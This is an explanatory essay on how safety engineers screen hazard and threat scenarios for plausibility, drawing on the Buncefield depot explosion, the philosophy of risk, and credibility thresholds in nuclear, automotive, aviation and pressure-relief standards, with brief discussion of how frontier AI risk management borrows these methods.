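# How safety assurance judges whether hazard and threat scenarios are plausible

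## Where plausibility judgements enter a safety assessment

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that establishes that a dangerous technology is safe enough to use and makes that case to others. It developed in industries such as nuclear power, aerospace and chemicals, where a failure can kill people or poison the land around a site. Practitioners start by listing what could go wrong. Any competent team can list far more possibilities than it has time to study, so someone has to decide which deserve detailed work. That decision is a judgement of plausibility, which engineers usually phrase as whether a scenario is "credible". Companies that build advanced AI systems now face the same question about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control.

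### Hazards, scenarios and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a petrol storage tank that is still filling after its level gauge has stuck is in a hazardous state, even though no harm has occurred yet. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide behind many product-safety standards, defines a hazard more broadly as a "potential source of harm". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts this broader definition, under which the petrol itself is a hazard.

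A scenario is a described chain of events from a starting cause to a harm. For example, a petrol tank's gauge sticks, the pipeline keeps pumping, the switch that should cut the supply fails, petrol runs over the rim, the vapour spreads, and a spark ignites it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a well-formed scenario should name the initiating hazard, the surrounding conditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. This detail lets a reviewer judge plausibility by checking whether each event could really follow from the last, which is impossible with a bare claim such as "the tank could explode".

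Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Touzet and colleagues also cite an older, three-part formulation from 1981 by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The scenario comes first because assessors have to specify what can happen before they can estimate how likely it is.

If a saboteur disables the switch, the same overflow becomes a threat scenario, in which an intelligent adversary deliberately causes the harm. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which path and with which capabilities. Fields use the term differently, which causes some confusion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that threat modelling in cybersecurity means finding the threats to a system, while AI researchers sometimes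 use it for the threats that the system poses to others. Touzet and colleagues use the term only for cases with an adversary, but AI safety researchers often also use it for cases where the AI system itself is the source of the danger.

The last term, "safety case", means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

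### The order of work

Standards differ in their details, but Ziosi and colleagues find five stages that most of them share: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In rough outline, the team first decides which system and uses it is assessing and how much risk it would accept. It then lists scenarios, screens them, and works out the causes, consequences and likelihood of those that remain. Next it adds safeguards, removing the hazard altogether if it can and otherwise making the harm less likely or less severe. Finally, it argues in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The usual British test is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the organisation that owns the risk to stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The team returns to earlier steps when later findings require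 it, and should keep revising the safety case until the system goes out of service.

Judgements of plausibility are made throughout the five stages rather than in a separate screening stage. During planning, the team decides which misuses of the system are reasonably foreseeable. During identification, it typically holds structured workshops. In one common format, the hazard and operability study, participants take each parameter of a process, such as flow or pressure, and ask what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of it. These workshops focus on credible events, so participants may never record an idea they consider far-fetched. Analysts then choose which scenarios to quantify. Touzet and colleagues advise spending limited effort on the scenarios likely to contribute most to the overall risk. This is sensible, but it requires analysts to have a rough idea of the answer before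 they have done the calculation.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, analyse a robot that may meet an object on its planned path. They combine what is really there, what the robot believes is there, and what the robot then does. Of the nine combinations in their extract, they mark four as collisions, two as possible obstructions, two as safe and one as "Not possible". In the last case, an object is present, the robot believes the path is clear, and the robot changes course to avoid the object. They presumably rule this out because the robot cannot steer around something it has not detected. That verdict follows almost from logic, but most screening verdicts have a weaker basis, such as experience with similar equipment or a sense of how people behave.

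This kind of systematic listing can also keep scenarios that intuition would have dropped because they look harmless. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist. Stopping seems cautious, but the car behind may run into the stopped car.

Once a scenario fails the screen, nobody traces its causes or designs a safeguard against it, and it appears in the safety case only as an exclusion, if at all. The argument template of Hawkins and colleagues centres on the claim that the developers have sufficiently mitigated all hazardous scenarios, but this can cover only the scenarios on the list. The guidance therefore requires a separate check on whether the list is complete, for instance a review by an independent expert or a simulation that explores other combinations of events. Ziosi and colleagues add that the risk register,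 the document in which a team records the risks it has found, should state the scope and assumptions under which the team looked, which at least lets a later reader see the limits of the search.

### Three kinds of answer for one tank

Suppose the owners of the petrol tank ask their engineers whether an overfill deserves attention. The engineers could answer with a binary label, calling the scenario credible because gauges sometimes stick and the flow from a pipeline does not stop by itself. Some industries tie this label to a screening threshold, a frequency below which a scenario may be set aside.

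They could instead rate likelihood and severity in categories, such as "unlikely" and "major", and read off a combined rating from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The British government's National Risk Register compares pandemics and cyberattacks this way. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also accepts answers of this form.

Or they could estimate a number. The figures here are invented for illustration. The tank takes 100 deliveries a year. The gauge sticks during one delivery in 1,000, the operators fail to notice a stuck gauge one time in ten, and the cut-off switch fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The expected frequency of overflow is then

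100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. An ignition would be rarer still, since not every overflow meets a spark.

The multiplication is only right if each figure already takes account of the failures before it. If the poor maintenance that lets the gauge stick also leaves the switch dead one time in ten, the estimate rises to 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years, although the tank's design hasn't changed. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. Calculations like the tank example are used in practice. *Response to the Buncefield incident*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists a research report reviewing such analyses of tank overfills. Buncefield is where the scenario happened.

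### Keeping too much and dropping too much

When screening scenarios, a team may mistakenly keep one that could not happen or drop one that could. Keeping an impossible scenario wastes effort and may draw people away from more serious candidates, but the mistake tends to come to light because somebody then studies the scenario closely and is well placed to find the step that could not occur. A dropped scenario gets no such study, so the mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

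The Buncefield depot, a large fuel store at Hemel Hempstead north of London, had screened out a version of the tank scenario. On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to receive unleaded petrol by pipeline. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent body that supervised the official inquiry, described the sequence of events in its initial report of July 2006. From about 03:00 the level gauge reading stayed the same while petrol kept flowing in at some 550 cubic metres an hour. At about 05:20 the tank was full, and the system that should have shut off the supply apparently did not operate. Petrol poured down the outside of the tank, broke into droplets and mixed with the air. The cloud spread about 250 metres in all directions, according to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional institution. It exploded at 06:01 that Sunday morning, killing nobody, and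 the fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks.

According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, operators and planners had based their safety and planning assumptions for fuel depots like Buncefield on fires in pools of spilled liquid. A large cloud of vapour escaping from a storage tank was not considered a "sufficiently credible scenario" in decisions about what could be built nearby. The zone within which planners had to consult the regulator about new buildings was calculated from a different worst case, in which the largest petrol tank suddenly collapsed and a pool fire followed. The walls around the tanks could hold liquid but did little against vapour, which flowed over them. The pumphouse that supplied cooling water to the whole site stood beside the tank enclosure and downhill from it. The vapour cloud probably entered the pumphouse and exploded there, and the site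 immediately lost its fire-fighting water.

The depot's operators and the regulator had considered a vapour cloud at the gantry where road tankers loaded, and judged that it posed less danger outside the site than a large pool fire. They had not considered a vapour cloud that started elsewhere.

It is less clear how much a better screening decision alone would have achieved. A method in use at the time would have predicted blast pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks next to the depot, roughly enough to damage ceilings and dislodge roof tiles. The investigators' best estimate of the actual pressure was 700 to 1,000 millibars, enough to destroy any unreinforced building. Analysts who kept the scenario might therefore have predicted mild damage and ranked it low. They would still have had a reason to ask about the pumphouse and about a cut-off switch on which so much depended.

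The gap went unnoticed for so long partly because a site can run for decades without experiencing a scenario that was wrongly dropped. If a scenario has a true frequency of once in 1,000 years, a site has about a 96% chance of running for forty years without seeing it. Engineers therefore can't tell from quiet decades whether they were right to drop the scenario, but they can see the money wasted on unnecessary analysis in the current year's budget.

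The record of past accidents was also hard to interpret. The chairman of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board recalled, in a covering note to the *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (August 2007), that British industry and its experts commonly took the explosion to be unprecedented, and that the Board had at first accepted this. Earlier explosions of large petrol vapour clouds then came to light, none of which seemed to have been thoroughly investigated. The initial report lists seven incidents between 1962 and 1999 with similarities to Buncefield. Four of them involved overfilled petrol tanks, at Newark in New Jersey, Naples, Jacksonville in Florida, and Laem Chabang in Thailand. The Board was careful about what these cases prove, because obstacles such as pipework can speed up a flame and strengthen a blast, and Buncefield appeared to have fewer of them than some of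 the earlier sites. Even so, the list would have been enough to show that an overfilled tank can produce an explosive cloud, which is the question screening has to settle.

All seven incidents happened in very light wind or none. HSE's later *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* found the same conditions in a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions. This pattern can help engineers work out when the scenario is most dangerous, but they have no reason to look for it if they have already dropped the scenario from their list.

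Buncefield is one accident, famous because the assumptions failed, so it doesn't show how often screening goes wrong. It does give a reason to keep doubtful scenarios when the possible harm is large, but that policy has no obvious limit. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model's release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and a calculation that multiplies probability by severity would then let that scenario outweigh everything else. They look to the test of reasonable practicability to avoid this result. The test helps decide how much to spend on a risk, but someone must still judge whether the negligible chance is real.

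### What AI developers have borrowed

AI developers adopted these methods largely because they had a track record in other industries. Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the dramatic safety gains in nuclear power and aviation to disciplined risk management, including risk modelling. The early proposals for AI safety cases cited the same industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research programme in 2024.

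Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety has borrowed safety cases from other industries only superficially. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions taken throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases, in their reading, consist mostly of arguments made at release that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. If AI safety cases leave out the techniques that made safety cases work in other industries, the track record of those industries is no longer a reason to trust the AI version. This seems right, although a technique can still prove useful in a new field for reasons unrelated to its track record elsewhere.

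Ziosi and colleagues call risk modelling for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) "nascent" compared with other safety-critical sectors. They credit some recent progress, including nine risk models for cyberattacks that break each attack into steps and estimate the steps separately. However, most developers still decide what is acceptable by capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds address only one link in a scenario, whether the model could help, and leave open who would use that help, against what target, and what else they would need.

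Assessors also have little material to screen. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that attracted attention, relative to likely or severe ones. In petrol storage, at least four explosions after tank overfills were on record before 2005, but nobody had compiled them. No comparable record exists for some of the gravest AI scenarios, such as a loss of human control, and Ziosi and colleagues list the systematic identification of unprecedented events as an unsolved problem.

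## What plausible means beside possible, probable, credible and foreseeable

When there is no record of past cases, as with the gravest AI scenarios, assessors can often do little more than ask whether a scenario is plausible. Some use the word to mean that a coherent causal path leads from the starting event to the harm, others that the scenario is likely enough to matter, and others that the evidence for it is good enough. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree about whether it is plausible.

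Two cases help separate the meanings. In the first, an airliner accidentally crashes onto one particular petrol depot. Engineers understand every step, and accident records let them estimate how often it would happen. Suppose the estimate is once in ten million years. The second case comes from *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), an article on how to argue about the risks of nanotechnology. Doctors use microscopic devices to carry drugs to the right organ, and after many years the devices turn out to be severely toxic. Hansson offers this as something that might be so, without any particular evidence for it, and nobody could usefully estimate its probability.

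### Path, likelihood and evidence

The causal-path meaning is familiar in medicine. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes "biological plausibility" as an argument that ties clinical results to a well-evidenced causal pathway. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor would explain how the device reads a light signal that tracks blood flow. OpenAI uses "plausible" in a related sense when it asks whether anyone can identify a causal pathway from an AI capability to severe harm.

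By this test, the airliner crash is plausible because anyone can describe how it would happen. The answer for the drug carriers depends on how much detail the reviewer wants. "The particles might build up in the liver and damage it" describes a rough path, but a toxicologist would ask whether the particles reach the liver, whether they stay there, and what they do to the cells. Williams and colleagues want evidence for the pathway as well as a description of it, so their test is stricter than one that any coherent story can pass.

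In the likelihood sense, a scenario is plausible if it has a real chance of happening. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about how moral values may change in future, wants to exclude possibilities that "do not stand a serious chance of becoming actual", because they distract from the rest. He also notes that there has been little reflection on what this requirement means. If a "serious chance" means anything above once in a million years, the airliner crash is not plausible. Nobody can estimate a likelihood for the drug carriers, so a reviewer who insists on a number has to invent one or drop the scenario.

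When "plausible" means "supported by evidence", it is hard to apply because the reviewer has to decide what the evidence should support. For the airliner, there is strong evidence that such a crash can happen and equally strong evidence that it almost certainly won't happen at this depot. For the drug carriers, there is no evidence either way unless similar materials have already harmed someone.

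### Likelihood combined with knowledge

Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed how risk analysts define and use the word "plausibility". Most definitions treat it as a way of expressing uncertainty. Some analysts prefer it to probability because it is purely qualitative and so seems to suit cases where probabilities are hard to assign. Glette-Iversen and colleagues found that existing definitions leave its connection to risk and uncertainty unclear. They concluded that plausibility combines a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge supporting it, and that analysts should state both, using imprecise probabilities for the likelihood and a rating for the strength of knowledge.

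This removes much of the word's appeal. In her doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, Glette-Iversen (2024) acknowledges that many people choose "plausible" to avoid precision. She attributes part of the word's recent popularity to its use in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She nevertheless argues that using it prudently requires some precision about both likelihood and knowledge.

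An imprecise probability is a range or a bound instead of a single figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that, for many events, a single exact number overstates how definite anyone's belief is or should be. A recorded discussion from the University of Stavanger (2025) gives the example of an analyst who puts the likelihood of a severe event at less than 1% and adds that the knowledge supporting this judgement is strong.

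The petrol tank from the previous section shows why both parts matter. An analyst who does not know how well the tank is maintained could report a range between the two invented estimates, from one overflow in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. But the range still depends on the assumed rate at which gauges stick. If that rate came from a brochure, the true frequency may lie outside the range, and readers need to know this. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) similarly question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes in general.

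Rating the strength of knowledge brings its own difficulties. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, examine a scheme that Roger Flage and Terje Aven published in 2009, originally to rate uncertainty. In its later form, knowledge counts as strong only if all of these hold:

- the models are known to predict accurately enough;
- the assumptions are very reasonable;
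- there is plenty of reliable data;
- experts broadly agree.

Knowledge counts as weak if any of the opposite conditions holds, such as missing data or disagreement among experts. Anything in between is moderate. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that these categories overlap. Suppose the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict poorly. One assessor could call this knowledge weak because two of the conditions for weakness hold, while another could call it moderate because it seems to lie between the extremes.

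Flage and Aven responded in 2017 with a version in which assessors rate each of the four aspects separately and the worst rating becomes the overall one. This settles how to combine the ratings, but about four in five of the possible combinations come out as weak. Goerlandt and Reniers give an example that seems perverse. An analyst with strong data, strong expert judgement and sound assumptions, but no model, receives a rating of "strong". If a colleague with the same material also runs a crude model, the rating falls to "weak", although the colleague knows no less. Goerlandt and Reniers also doubt that two assessors would agree on what counts as "much" reliable data. It seems better to report the four ratings side by side, since most novel scenarios would be rated "weak" overall, which would not help anyone choose between them.

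For the airliner, the assessment would read "less than once in a million years, strong knowledge". For the drug carriers, it might read "anywhere from zero to one chance in five, weak knowledge", again with an invented figure. To decide whether to keep either scenario, a team still needs a rule, such as keeping any severe scenario whose upper bound is above a set threshold. Under that rule, the team would drop the airliner scenario and keep the drug carrier one, and a later reader could see why.

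### Possible, probable, credible, foreseeable

A scenario is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. On the usual philosophical account, it is physically possible if it also fits the laws of nature. A tank that delivers more petrol than ever went into it is logically possible but physically impossible. In *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, Gyenis (2025) argues that the philosopher John Norton's notions of possibility fit the intuitions of working physicists better than the usual account does.

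Physical possibility is too weak a test for screening, because nearly every scenario that engineers propose in a workshop will pass it. Verdicts of "not possible" also tend to rest on assumptions about causes. For example, Hawkins and colleagues judged it not possible for a robot to steer around an object it had not detected, but the robot could do so if it changed course for an unrelated reason. Excluding this case is safe because it is harmless, but a similar verdict on a dangerous case would deserve a second look.

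In ordinary speech, "probable" means more likely than not. Safety work rarely requires a scenario to be that likely before taking it seriously. A 1% yearly chance of an explosion is improbable, but it would still alarm a depot manager.

"Credible" is the engineers' term, and a scenario they call credible must be analysed and, where necessary, protected against. Calling a scenario "not credible" is therefore partly a decision about how to spend effort and money. Engineers may be quite sure that an airliner could hit a depot and still not treat the crash as a credible event when they design the depot.

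"Reasonably foreseeable" describes what a competent person should have anticipated, so it bears on responsibility. ISO/IEC Guide 51 applies the term to misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Standing on an office chair to change a light bulb is an example. A foreseeable event can also be very rare, as the airliner crash is. A manufacturer of the drug carriers could foresee that a new treatment may have late side effects, but could hardly foresee the particular kind of damage without some knowledge of the material.

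For each risk in the British government's National Risk Register, planners describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", roughly the worst plausible version of the event after they exclude highly unlikely variations. This scenario sets how severe an event they should prepare for and is not a forecast. They rate its likelihood separately. Because the definition uses the word "plausible", it has all the ambiguity described above. The scenario also depends on which versions planners have thought of. The planners' worst case for Buncefield, for instance, left out the kind of explosion that happened there.

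### Plausible steps and improbable wholes

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier ones have happened. A reviewer who goes through them one at a time will find each step more likely than not. The probability of the whole chain is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. With ten such steps it would be below 3%. The reviewer may well come away with the confidence appropriate to a single step, because that is what each question was about.

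People also sometimes judge two events together to be more probable than one of them, a mistake the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman documented in 1983. They surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Relations are suspended whenever both events happen, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

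The same forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland would very probably have led to a diplomatic break, and the strength of that link raises the estimated probability of both happening.

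Each forecaster in this experiment saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to the broad event that had not occurred to the others, and sensibly given higher estimates. The others' estimates would then have been too low because they had not thought hard enough about how the event might happen. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when one person judged both a broad statement and a more specific one. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first, which is impossible because everyone in the second group is also in the first.

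A related problem also supported the causal explanation. Asked which statement about one man was more probable, 58% of students picked "heart attack and over 55" over "heart attack". Only 29% made the corresponding error when the age belonged to an unrelated man.

Naming each event in a scenario from start to finish, as advised, makes the whole story more convincing but less probable. Analysts can partly correct for this by estimating the probabilities of the broad outcome and the detailed scenario side by side. If the detailed scenario gets the higher estimate, at least one estimate has to change, and the analyst should consider raising the estimate for the broad outcome as well as lowering the one for the detailed scenario.

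Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging probability by scenarios favours an outcome that a single sequence of likely steps would produce over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a harm has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, slightly higher than for the chain of five 0.7 steps. A team that considers the ten routes separately may dismiss them all as far-fetched, and so exclude this harm while keeping the one from the chain, which is about as likely.

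### Arguments from mere possibility

Some warnings offer neither a probability nor much evidence. Hansson calls them mere possibility arguments and sets out their form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore A should not be done.

He also describes a positive version, in which A should go ahead because it can lead to something good. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology argued this way as often as its critics did.

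Hansson accepts some such arguments. A visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone says that it might be loaded. The visitor should put it down, even though there is no reason to believe that it is loaded. With the drug carriers, however, Hansson thinks the bare possibility of late toxicity is a much weaker reason to stop the research, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. The argument is stronger in the pistol case, apparently because pulling the trigger would achieve nothing.

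But anyone can construct such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. The alternatives could too, so this possibility doesn't help in choosing between them. Hansson proposes two tests for finding the possibilities that are relevant to a decision.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an effect of A that is opposite to B and at least as plausible and important. For example, nanotechnology might produce brain implants that control behaviour, but it might also produce implants that restore movement to disabled people. Hansson concedes in a note that, strictly, an equally weighty opposite effect only cancels the original argument and does not establish that A should go ahead.

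The test of alternative causes is whether B is just as plausible without A. Critics said that nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, including one funded in its place. He likewise argues that the promise of cheap desalination was no reason to favour nanotechnology over other fields, because nobody knew which would deliver it.

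Neither test requires numbers. However, Hansson counts two possibilities as equally plausible when nobody can tell them apart, so ignorance alone can defeat a warning. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to abandon a technology. In screening, the decision is usually only whether to spend some weeks studying a scenario, and a weaker argument should be enough for that. Those weeks are still taken from other work, and Hansson warns in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics can do harm if they draw attention away from more urgent problems.

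David Resnik, an American bioethicist, sets a similar limit in his defence of the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty should not prevent people from guarding against serious harm. *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004) sets out his version for doctors and patients. In outline, he argues that they must often choose without evidence about the outcomes, and that waiting for certainty could let a serious harm happen. But every option, including doing nothing, carries merely possible harms, so a rule that required action against all of them would give no guidance. Resnik concludes that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on the balance of benefit and harm, and on realism, proportionality and consistency.

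Where the evidence will not support a probability, Resnik would judge plausibility by the standards scientists apply to a hypothesis, such as whether it is coherent, consistent with what they know and able to explain something. Glette-Iversen and colleagues would ask for a rough likelihood even there. Their position seems better suited to screening, because a team that studies one threat and sets another aside has usually compared how likely they are, unless it chose between them by severity. Stating the comparison lets others challenge it.

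### The objection from novel dangers

Plausibility tests may favour dangers that people already understand. A new danger has no accident record, perhaps no known mechanism, and few experts who have studied it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that regulators often disregarded chances of harm because nobody had proved a causal connection, as with asbestos and lung disease. Proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Evidence may also exist that nobody has collected, as with the tank explosions before Buncefield.

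Defenders of the tests can reply that the regulators' mistake over asbestos was to demand proof, a much higher standard than plausibility. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes a modest form of precaution that drops only the requirement to be fully certain of a threat before acting, and leaves open how to weigh drawbacks against benefits. This reply works once somebody has noticed sick workers, but it is weaker for a danger that has left no trace yet.

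A still weaker test for those cases, accepting any scenario that current science cannot rule out, would readmit nearly everything the other tests were meant to exclude, including the drug carriers and many worse stories about them. Hansson is more selective. He suggests that an uncertain danger is more serious, even without a probability, if it is new, if nothing limits its spread in space or time, or if it interferes with a complex system in balance. A self-replicating device released into the sea would have all three features, while a drug carrier that stays inside the patient has perhaps one.

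The 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. In response to the objection that only the engineers had objective probabilities, it argues that the difference is one of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers commonly work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

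The article also considers the problem that Feakins and colleagues raised about negligible chances of catastrophe, which writers on existential risk call "Pascal's mugging". It accepts the point but replies that any practical response must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. It adds that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. They are, but an expert's high figure can still be poorly founded, so a reviewer would want to know which data, models and assumptions support it, and how far other experts agree.

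## Credible or not credible: yes-or-no screening in engineering

In several industries, a regulator or standards committee has written down when engineers may set a scenario aside, so they do not have to debate what "plausible" means each time. The rules all give a yes or a no, but they use different criteria. The rules for nuclear sites and aircraft use a number, the rule for cars uses the category "incredible", and the rule for pressure vessels depends on how many unrelated things have to go wrong at once.

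### Frequency limits at nuclear sites

A nuclear plant may stand near a railway that carries explosives or a factory that stores toxic gas. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must decide which accidents at such places belong in the design basis, the set of events that the plant must withstand. *Evaluation of Potential Accidents*, part of the NRC's standard for reviewing proposed sites, requires the design basis to include each type of accident expected to cause "potential exposures" above the federal radiation guidelines more often than about once in ten million years (10⁻⁷ per year).

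The limit applies to the rate of radiation exposures above the guidelines, not the rate of accidents outside the site. In an invented example, a train explodes close enough to matter once in 100,000 years, and one in 200 of those explosions damages the plant badly enough to cause such an exposure. The exposure rate is then 0.00001 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is below the limit, so the team may leave the explosion out.

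Good data for such rare events seldom exist, so the NRC accepts an initiating event, such as the explosion itself, at about 10⁻⁶ per year if "reasonable qualitative arguments" show that the realistic probability is lower. An older edition of its *Standard Review Plan*, the general manual for reviewing reactor applications, applied the 10⁻⁶ figure to the exposures and called for a "conservative calculation", meaning one that errs towards overstating the risk. In both versions, the 10⁻⁶ figure allows for pessimism in the calculation and does not replace the lower objective. The plan lists a March 2007 revision as the latest edition of its section on these accidents.

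An applicant needs more than a low probability estimate to satisfy the rule. NRC staff check the data and models behind the estimate, and they do their own probability analysis if the hazard could affect the licence. They check whether each variable is independent of the others and, where possible, test the model against observed accident rates. They acknowledge that accurate figures for unprecedented hazards are hard to obtain, and that they must use judgement about the overall risk.

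The limit is lower for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site the US government chose for burying spent nuclear fuel. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) provides that the Department of Energy's assessments "shall not include consideration of very unlikely features, events, or processes", meaning those with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. The wording was the same in January 2025, according to the legal database FindLaw. A parallel regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments* (2013), has the same limit.

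This figure is a tenth of the one for reactor sites, but it applies to the probability of the event itself, regardless of the harm that would follow. The Department must exclude any event less likely than this. An earlier version of *Limits on performance assessments* set the limit at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal, which is the same annual rate. Under the later version, the Department must also project effects beyond 10,000 years. Over a million years, an event at the limit has about a 1% chance of happening.

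Events with a yearly chance between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million count as "unlikely". They stay in the main assessment, but the Department must leave them out when it assesses groundwater and human intrusion into the repository. So the same event can be credible for one purpose and not for another. The Department may also skip more frequent events if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years, which is a judgement about consequences rather than rarity.

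### Double jeopardy in pressure relief

A pressure vessel normally has a relief valve that opens before the vessel bursts, and engineers size the valve for the worst credible cause of overpressure. *Evaluating Overpressure Scenario Credibility* (2024), a conference abstract, says engineers usually start with any scenario that can occur, "regardless of likelihood or credibility", but that arguments from likelihood have become more common.

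One of these arguments is "double jeopardy". A trade article, Fluid Handling Pro's *Modern Design Considerations for Pressure Relief Systems*, defines it as "simultaneous occurrence of two or more unrelated causes of overpressure" and says that engineers should not design for it. A typical case is a fire under the vessel in the same hour that an operator closes the outlet for an unrelated reason. The governing standard is the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure-relieving and Depressuring Systems* (2022), whose current edition dates from 2020 with later corrections.

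The convention has no numerical threshold. The engineer has to show that the causes are unrelated, which usually means that no process, mechanical or electrical link connects them. The reasoning behind it is that two rare events seldom coincide. If each upset happens once in ten years and lasts eight hours, the expected rate of overlap is

0.1 × 0.1 × (16 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.000018 per year,

or about once in 55,000 years. (The 16 is the two durations added together, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.) This is rare, but it is some 180 times as frequent as the nuclear objective. An engineer who invokes double jeopardy has therefore not shown that a scenario would pass a frequency test.

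### Incredible situations on the road and in the air

Carmakers screen hazards using ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* that a team combines each hazard with a driving situation and rates the resulting event for severity, exposure and controllability. The three ratings determine an "integrity level", which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system.

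The 2018 edition rates exposure from E4, for situations that arise on almost every drive, down to E1, for those that most drivers meet less than once a year. Below E1 is E0, "incredible". An event in E0 receives no integrity level and the team does not pursue it, but the standard requires the team to record a reason for each exclusion. The standard gives no frequency for E0. Its examples are an aeroplane landing on a motorway and natural disasters.

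E0 describes the driving situation, not the fault. Khatun and colleagues give the example of a camera that misses a lane marking while an automated car changes lanes on a straight highway in sunny weather. This event cannot be E0, even if the manufacturer has excellent evidence that the camera almost never fails this way, because cars often change lanes in sunny weather.

For large passenger aircraft, American and European certification rules require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from any single failure. The regulators' guidance defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, so low that nobody expects the failure during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. No test programme could demonstrate such a rate, so manufacturers support the claim with analysis, component data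 and engineering judgement.

"Extremely improbable" therefore differs from the other labels, because a manufacturer must justify it with detailed analysis, whereas the others are mostly ways of avoiding such analysis. Aircraft engineers must also study combinations of independent failures, which designers of relief valves may set aside as "double jeopardy". Nor may aircraft engineers excuse a catastrophic single failure by showing that it is rare.

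### Grounds for a negative label

A team that calls a scenario "not credible" may mean that it cannot happen, that it is too rare, that it would do little harm, that a worse scenario already covers it, or that the industry does not count scenarios of that kind. A reviewer who wants to challenge the verdict needs to know which, because each reason requires different counter-evidence.

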